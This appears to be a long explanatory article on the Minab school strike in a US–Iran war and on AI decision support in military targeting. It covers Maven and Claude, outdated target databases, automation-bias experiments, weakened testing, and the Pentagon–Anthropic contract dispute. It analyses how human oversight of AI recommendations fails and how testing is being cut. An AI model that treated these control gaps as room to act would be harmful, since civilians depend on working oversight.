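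### How the US military used it against Iran

Maven and Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. By March 11 the US had hit 5,500 targets. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded US forces in the region, said that day that AI tools did in seconds what used to take hours or days, and that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot".

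Accounts differ on what "suggested" means. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), which carries a Washington Post report, states that Maven identified the targets, supplied precise coordinates and ranked them by importance, but also quotes a former senior defense official who said the US had spent decades compiling targets for a possible war with Iran. Albergotti's sources said AI mostly helps find unknown or moving targets, while fixed sites come from lists that people compile in advance. Both accounts could be right if Maven mainly sorted and ranked sites already on a list. A site's rank would then show how important the military considered it, but not whether anyone had recently checked what was there.

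Human review depends on the time available as well as the number of targets. Suppose a proper check takes 30 minutes. A thousand targets then require 500 hours of work, which three people could do in the four weeks before a war. Doing the same work in the last 24 hours would take about 63 people, each working an eight-hour shift. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that planners added hundreds of locations in the final weeks, and that older targets may not have gone through updated checks. It isn't known whether the school was one of the late additions or one of the older targets.

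### The strike on the school in Minab

The Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school stood beside a Revolutionary Guard navy base and had once been part of it. According to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, satellite pictures show that between 2013 and 2016 a fence or wall went up between the two, watchtowers disappeared, and the school got its own entrances and a sports field. The school also had an online presence for years.

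Three missiles hit the compound on the morning of February 28. After the first, the principal reportedly moved pupils to a prayer room and called their parents, and the second missile hit that room. There is no final count of the dead. Iranian state media reported both 168 and at least 175 deaths, while figures from a UN fact-finding mission imply at least 156.

President Donald Trump initially said that Iran was responsible. The next day, ProPublica reports, the research group Bellingcat authenticated a video of a Tomahawk cruise missile striking next to the school. The United States is the only party to the war known to have Tomahawks. A preliminary US military inquiry then concluded that American forces were probably responsible and had relied on outdated data.

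The most detailed explanation comes from a Los Angeles Times report that The Decoder summarizes. In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital tool. The tool had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached the commanders. Others reviewed the building several times without updating its entry. The database, called MIDB, dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on manual input. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule, and the US Government Accountability Office criticized the system's long-standing deficiencies in 2020.

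Several later checks could have caught the error. US doctrine includes target vetting, which tests the intelligence behind a target, but vetting is optional, and it is unclear whether anyone requested it here. Albergotti's sources said people would normally recheck each target 24 to 48 hours before a strike and send any anomaly to computer-vision software that compares old and new images. A reviewer who saw only old information would have had little reason to ask for that comparison. A source quoted by The Intercept (2026) said reviewers should also corroborate a target with other intelligence and establish, as close to real time as possible, whether civilians are present.

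### What is known about AI's part

The US military used Maven and Claude in the campaign, but no public evidence shows that either nominated the school. It is also unknown whether Maven displayed the outdated entry, Claude summarized it, or an officer relied on either. Officials have called an AI error unlikely. Albergotti's sources blame the people who built the target lists. They argue that AI would probably not have made this mistake because a simple internet search could have revealed the school.

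That last argument depends on the software's data and instructions. AI software could have found the school if someone had connected it to current images or the internet and told it to look for civilian use. Software that read only the official database would have identified the site as a naval facility. Just Security raises the possibility that Maven took in the old entry and passed it on with "a false aura of analytical confidence". If so, a precise coordinate and a high priority could have made the entry look better checked than it was, although the error would still have come from the database.

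The quality of Maven's detectors probably mattered little in the school strike, because the school was in plain view, at an address the military had held on file for years. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites a Ukrainian drone developer who saw a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare in the strike. A developer quoted by Air Force Times said that automatic targeting captures less than half of targets because of camouflage, but that problem, like Maven's early difficulty with tanks in snow, concerns hidden objects.

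Mistakes like this also happened before the military had such tools. In 1999 the US bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly because of an outdated map. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, groups Minab with two strikes in Afghanistan, a 2015 strike on a medical facility that killed at least 42 people and a 2021 strike that killed ten civilians.

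The official findings would settle some of these questions. Stewart and Ali (2026) report in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that members of Congress called for their release in July. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cites a later CNN report that the military had delayed an intelligence review of the strike. In October the Pentagon planned to withhold its report until after the November elections, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026).

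In September the UN mission concluded that the strike was aimed at the school building, which rules out a stray missile meant for the base next door. It found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the US had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the White House dismissed the findings. The mission's conclusion about the aim point is consistent with the explanation of an outdated record, because the US could have aimed at the building without knowing it was a school.

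### A wrong record and a wrongly trained model

A wrong database entry and a wrongly trained model can produce the same wrong target on an officer's screen, but they need different remedies.

| | Wrong database entry | Wrongly trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Location of the error | One record and its copies | The model's weights |
| What it affects | One place | Anything that resembles the mislabeled examples |
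| How to find it | Compare the record with recent evidence | Test the model on cases with known answers |
| How to fix it | Correct the record and every copy | Correct or add training data, retrain and test again |

Retraining Maven's detectors would not have changed the entry for the school. If a detector had learned to mistake walled schools for barracks, correcting the Minab entry would have protected that school but left others exposed. An investigator can tell a record error from a model error by correcting the record and running the system again on the same inputs. If the site disappears from the target list, the error came from the record. If a detector still marks the building as military from a current image, the model itself is faulty.

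A wrong record can become a training error. If engineers built a training set from satellite pictures of every site in the target database and used the database's categories as labels, a picture of a playground would be labeled "naval facility". One such example among thousands would probably have little effect. But former military buildings often become schools, clinics or offices, and if the database regularly misses these conversions, the model will learn to treat signs of civilian use as compatible with a military label. Correcting the database afterwards would not by itself correct the model. There is no evidence that this happened with Maven.

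Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that software could compare every entry in the database with public services such as Google Maps and send conflicts to a person. Such a check doesn't have to be very precise. Suppose that 50 of 10,000 entries are really civilian sites, and that the software catches 45 of them but also flags 3 percent of the correct entries. Analysts would have to review 344 entries instead of 10,000, and only 13 percent of the flags would be justified. That precision would be terrible for a system that proposes targets, but here it would only mean about 300 unnecessary reviews. The five missed sites are the greater concern, because analysts may assume that an entry without a flag is correct.

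Public maps can also be wrong, and an enemy could add a fictitious school to one to protect a depot. The software should therefore only prompt a review, and the reviewer needs a recent image or another independent source. If two reports both copied the old database entry, their agreement would not show that the entry is correct.

### How well people catch a machine's mistakes

Military officials mention human review more often than any other check. Its main weakness is automation bias, a tendency to trust a machine more than its accuracy justifies. People with this bias may follow bad advice (an error of commission) or fail to act because the machine gave no warning (an error of omission). Algorithm aversion is the opposite mistake, rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the American warship *Vincennes*, whose crew shot down an Iranian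 airliner in 1988 after disregarding correct information from the ship's combat system.

To measure both tendencies, the study compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public. Participants had to decide whether a pictured airplane belonged to their own country or an enemy, based on the taper of the wing and the shapes of the wingtip and tail. After five practice rounds, they had ten rounds with part of the plane obscured and a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds.

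In most rounds, participants gave an answer, received advice and could then change their minds. The researchers presented the advice as coming from an AI or a human analyst, described as either extensively tested or still in testing. They chose at random whether the advice was right. The remaining rounds had no advice. The researchers measured automation bias using only the five easier rounds, in which participants could check the plane against the guide.

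| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Counted as rejecting correct AI advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

These percentages include rounds in which the AI was right and couldn't mislead anyone. When its advice was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and experience with AI. The cadets were also influenced more by whether the adviser had been tested. They changed their answers in 8.5 percent of rounds when it was described as extensively tested and in 4.6 percent when it wasn't, and whether it was human or AI made no significant difference. The public reacted about equally to all the descriptions.

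The figures for rejected advice are harder to interpret because they seem to include rounds in which the cadet and the AI agreed from the start. Four of the nine conditions included AI advice, so 236 cadets would have had about 524 easier rounds with it, close to the 516 in the table. If the count does include rounds where they agreed, a cadet who was right and kept the answer would have counted as rejecting correct advice, and real algorithm aversion was much lower than 44 percent.

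The experiment can't establish that West Point's training caused the difference in automation bias. Participants weren't randomly assigned to be cadets, and the cadets were better at the task to begin with, scoring 77 percent during practice compared with the public's 52 percent. The public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in May 2025, after chatbots had become common. Fewer than half of the invited cadets took part, in exchange for a small amount of course credit. They were also students in peacetime, so their results may not apply to officers approving targets during a war.

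The conditions also differed from Maven's because the advice was wrong about half the time, which probably made people more careful. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people make more automation-bias errors when a system is almost always right, because they have less reason to keep checking. A targeting system that errs once in 200 cases may therefore get less scrutiny when it does err.

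From what is known, the Minab strike looks more like an error of omission, which the experiment did not measure. No warning is known to have appeared on the reviewers' screen, and nobody looked further. The cadets could also check the AI's advice against a picture of the plane, whereas the imagery of the school was reportedly seven years old. An attentive, skeptical reviewer relying on a picture that old could still approve the target.

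Review also requires people with the right skills. Jack Shanahan, who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a profession during two decades of counterterrorism, and that in 2017 he could barely find people for targeting jobs. He saw no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence. Wood and colleagues mention another common objection to decision-support systems, that they encourage action bias, a preference for doing something over waiting. A ranked list of targets with weapons already matched to them could have that effect, because approving a target is easier than finding a reason to reject it. Some officers said that checks on Lavender's suspects took seconds, although Kahn and colleagues think this was probably wrong.

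### Testing a system that keeps changing

Trained users may trust an adviser more when they hear that it has been tested, as the cadets did, so the testing has to be real. The main US rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon last revised in January 2023. It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Developers must test them under realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and senior officials must approve certain autonomous weapons before development and again before use. A system must go through testing again if machine learning changes how it operates.

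The directive covers weapons. Maven recommends targets to people, who then choose a weapon, so most of these requirements don't apply to it. But its recommendations can affect far more strikes than any single type of drone can.

The amount of testing needed depends on the error rate the military will accept. To be 95 percent confident that a detector mistakes fewer than one school bus in 1,000 for a military vehicle, testers must run it on about 3,000 different pictures of school buses without it making that mistake once (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). If they want the same confidence for snow, night and smoke separately, they need about 3,000 pictures for each. Once they have collected and labeled the pictures, a computer can run them through each new version of the detector in hours. Most of the work is in assembling the collection and keeping it up to date.

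A new version of a model needs the full test because retraining can improve overall accuracy while making some cases worse. Suppose a detector misses 200 of 1,000 tanks and wrongly flags 10 of 1,000 buses. After further training on winter footage, it misses 100 tanks but flags 40 buses. Total errors have fallen from 210 to 140, but the detector now wrongly flags four times as many buses, which puts more passengers at risk.

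In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation from 94 to 46 and ended its contractor support. The office approves the armed services' test plans for major programs, analyzes the results independently and reports them to Congress, though it does not run most tests itself. Hegseth argued that the office duplicated work done elsewhere and that the cut would save more than $300 million a year. The services can still test their own systems, but they also want those systems in use, and the cut leaves fewer people outside the services to challenge a favorable result.

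Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 puts further pressure on testing. It calls for the newest commercial models to reach the military within 30 days of public release. It also creates a board that can waive internal requirements not set by law, and lists testing and certification among the possible obstacles. The strategy explicitly treats moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfect alignment, meaning models that don't fully behave as intended. Testers can rerun existing test questions in 30 days, but that is hardly enough time to discover a new kind of failure in the field, understand it and write tests for it.

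### Whether retraining creates a new weapon

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires states to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be illegal in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol, but its policy also requires a legal review of new weapons.

The article doesn't define when a modified weapon becomes new. The International Committee of the Red Cross interprets the duty to review as covering changes to how an existing weapon functions. Under that reading, new paint on a drone needs no review, but software that lets the drone choose its own targets does. Retraining can fall anywhere between these two. A detector retrained on more winter pictures of the same tanks has the same task, but its error rates may have changed, as in the bus example. If engineers add the class "person",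 the drone can attack something it could not previously recognize, and the original review no longer covers its use.

A full legal review after every update would be impractical. Maven's first algorithms, for example, went through six versions in about eight days. A workable rule would be for lawyers to approve the weapon with limits on its targets, surroundings and error rates. Testers would then check every new version against those limits, and the weapon would go back to the lawyers if it exceeded a limit or received a new kind of target. This depends on testers being able to measure the error rates that matter legally, including those for civilians.

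An Article 36 review would not have prevented the strike on the school, because a Tomahawk is a lawful weapon. The relevant rule is Article 57, which requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. The US accepts much of this rule as customary law. Just Security argues that relying on years-old data is hard to reconcile with that duty when the target is a fixed building and commercial satellite images showed its new use. In the same analysis, which predates the UN mission's report, it says that a prosecution for intentionally attacking civilians is unlikely without proof that someone knew about the school, and that dereliction of duty under US military law is a more realistic charge.

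International talks have not filled the gap for decision-support systems because they concern autonomous weapons. A group of government experts discusses these weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The latest text that Kahn and colleagues cite, a provisional draft from May 2025, would have states "detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". In November 2025, 156 countries in a UN General Assembly committee voted for a resolution supporting work toward an agreement. Five countries, including the United States and Russia, voted against it. The expert group works by consensus, so a single country can block a result. Its mandate called for a report to the convention's review conference in November 2026.

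### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

A supplier can also set limits in its contract. Anthropic wanted safeguards to prevent its models from being used for mass surveillance of US citizens or in fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon refused and insisted that military software be available for "all lawful purposes". In late February 2026, just before the war, it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a term for companies whose products might endanger national security.

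Anthropic sued, and its lawyers pointed out that, according to press reports, the military had used Anthropic's tools in a major attack on Iran within hours of the government's measures against the company. They argued that the Pentagon was relying on a product in combat while calling it a danger. The Pentagon maintains that a private company should not be able to restrict lawful military operations. Emil Michael, its technology chief, also said that depending on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, because that model might have fallen behind its competitors.

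Martin (2026) reports in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* that the Pentagon's May agreements on AI for classified networks cover "lawful operational use" and leave Anthropic out. According to Vincent, the Pentagon had moved about 90 percent of its classified work away from Anthropic by September, and Maven had switched months earlier. The Pentagon had designated the company under two laws, which led to two court cases. A federal court in California had ruled in one, and Michael accused Anthropic of picking a favorable court. In the other, an appeals court in Washington had not suspended the designation, and Michael expected its decision within a month or two.

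Each side has a reasonable concern. A military can't easily plan an operation if a supplier might object to it, and elected governments are accountable for war in a way that companies aren't. But requiring only that a use be "lawful" is a weak safeguard if no specific law covers a new use, and a manufacturer may know better than its customer where its model is unreliable. From what is known, Anthropic's two limits would not have applied to the Minab strike, because people approved it and the limits allowed Claude to summarize intelligence and help rank targets.

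Replacing Claude was also a larger technical change than most retraining. Michael said that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT and found Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, much faster. Neither remark concerns accuracy. When two language models summarize the same report, only one might mention that a building has a playground. An evaluation would give both models the same intelligence files, including some with contradictory or outdated entries, and count how often each model pointed out the problem. The Pentagon has not published such a comparison.

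### Speed and retesting

The military case for speed is strongest where the enemy changes quickly. A mobile missile launcher may drive away within minutes. A detector that can't recognize a new decoy is also unsafe, and delaying its update for months of testing leaves soldiers with an older model whose errors are already known. The outdated record for Minab can also support the case for speed, since a faster system for updating the database might have delivered the analyst's 2019 note to the people who needed it.

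But that argument supports correcting information faster, not striking faster. The school was a fixed building that the US had kept on file for years. Because the US began the war, it could have spent a few more hours checking targets before the first day with little disadvantage. If a commander doubles the number of strikes without adding reviewers, the reviewers have half as much time for each target. Shanahan told the Washington Post that as the tempo of a war and the pressure to find targets increase, there have to be checks that catch mistakes before civilians die.

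Engineers can also speed up testing without skipping it. They can rerun a fixed set of cases on every version, keep the previous version ready in case the new one fails, and let the new one process live data for a few days while only testers see its output. In an emergency, a commander could allow an update for a single task, such as recognizing a new drone against the sky, and wait for fuller tests before using it over a city. For fixed targets, a rule could block a strike until someone has compared the target's record with a recent image, which in Minab would have shown the sports field.
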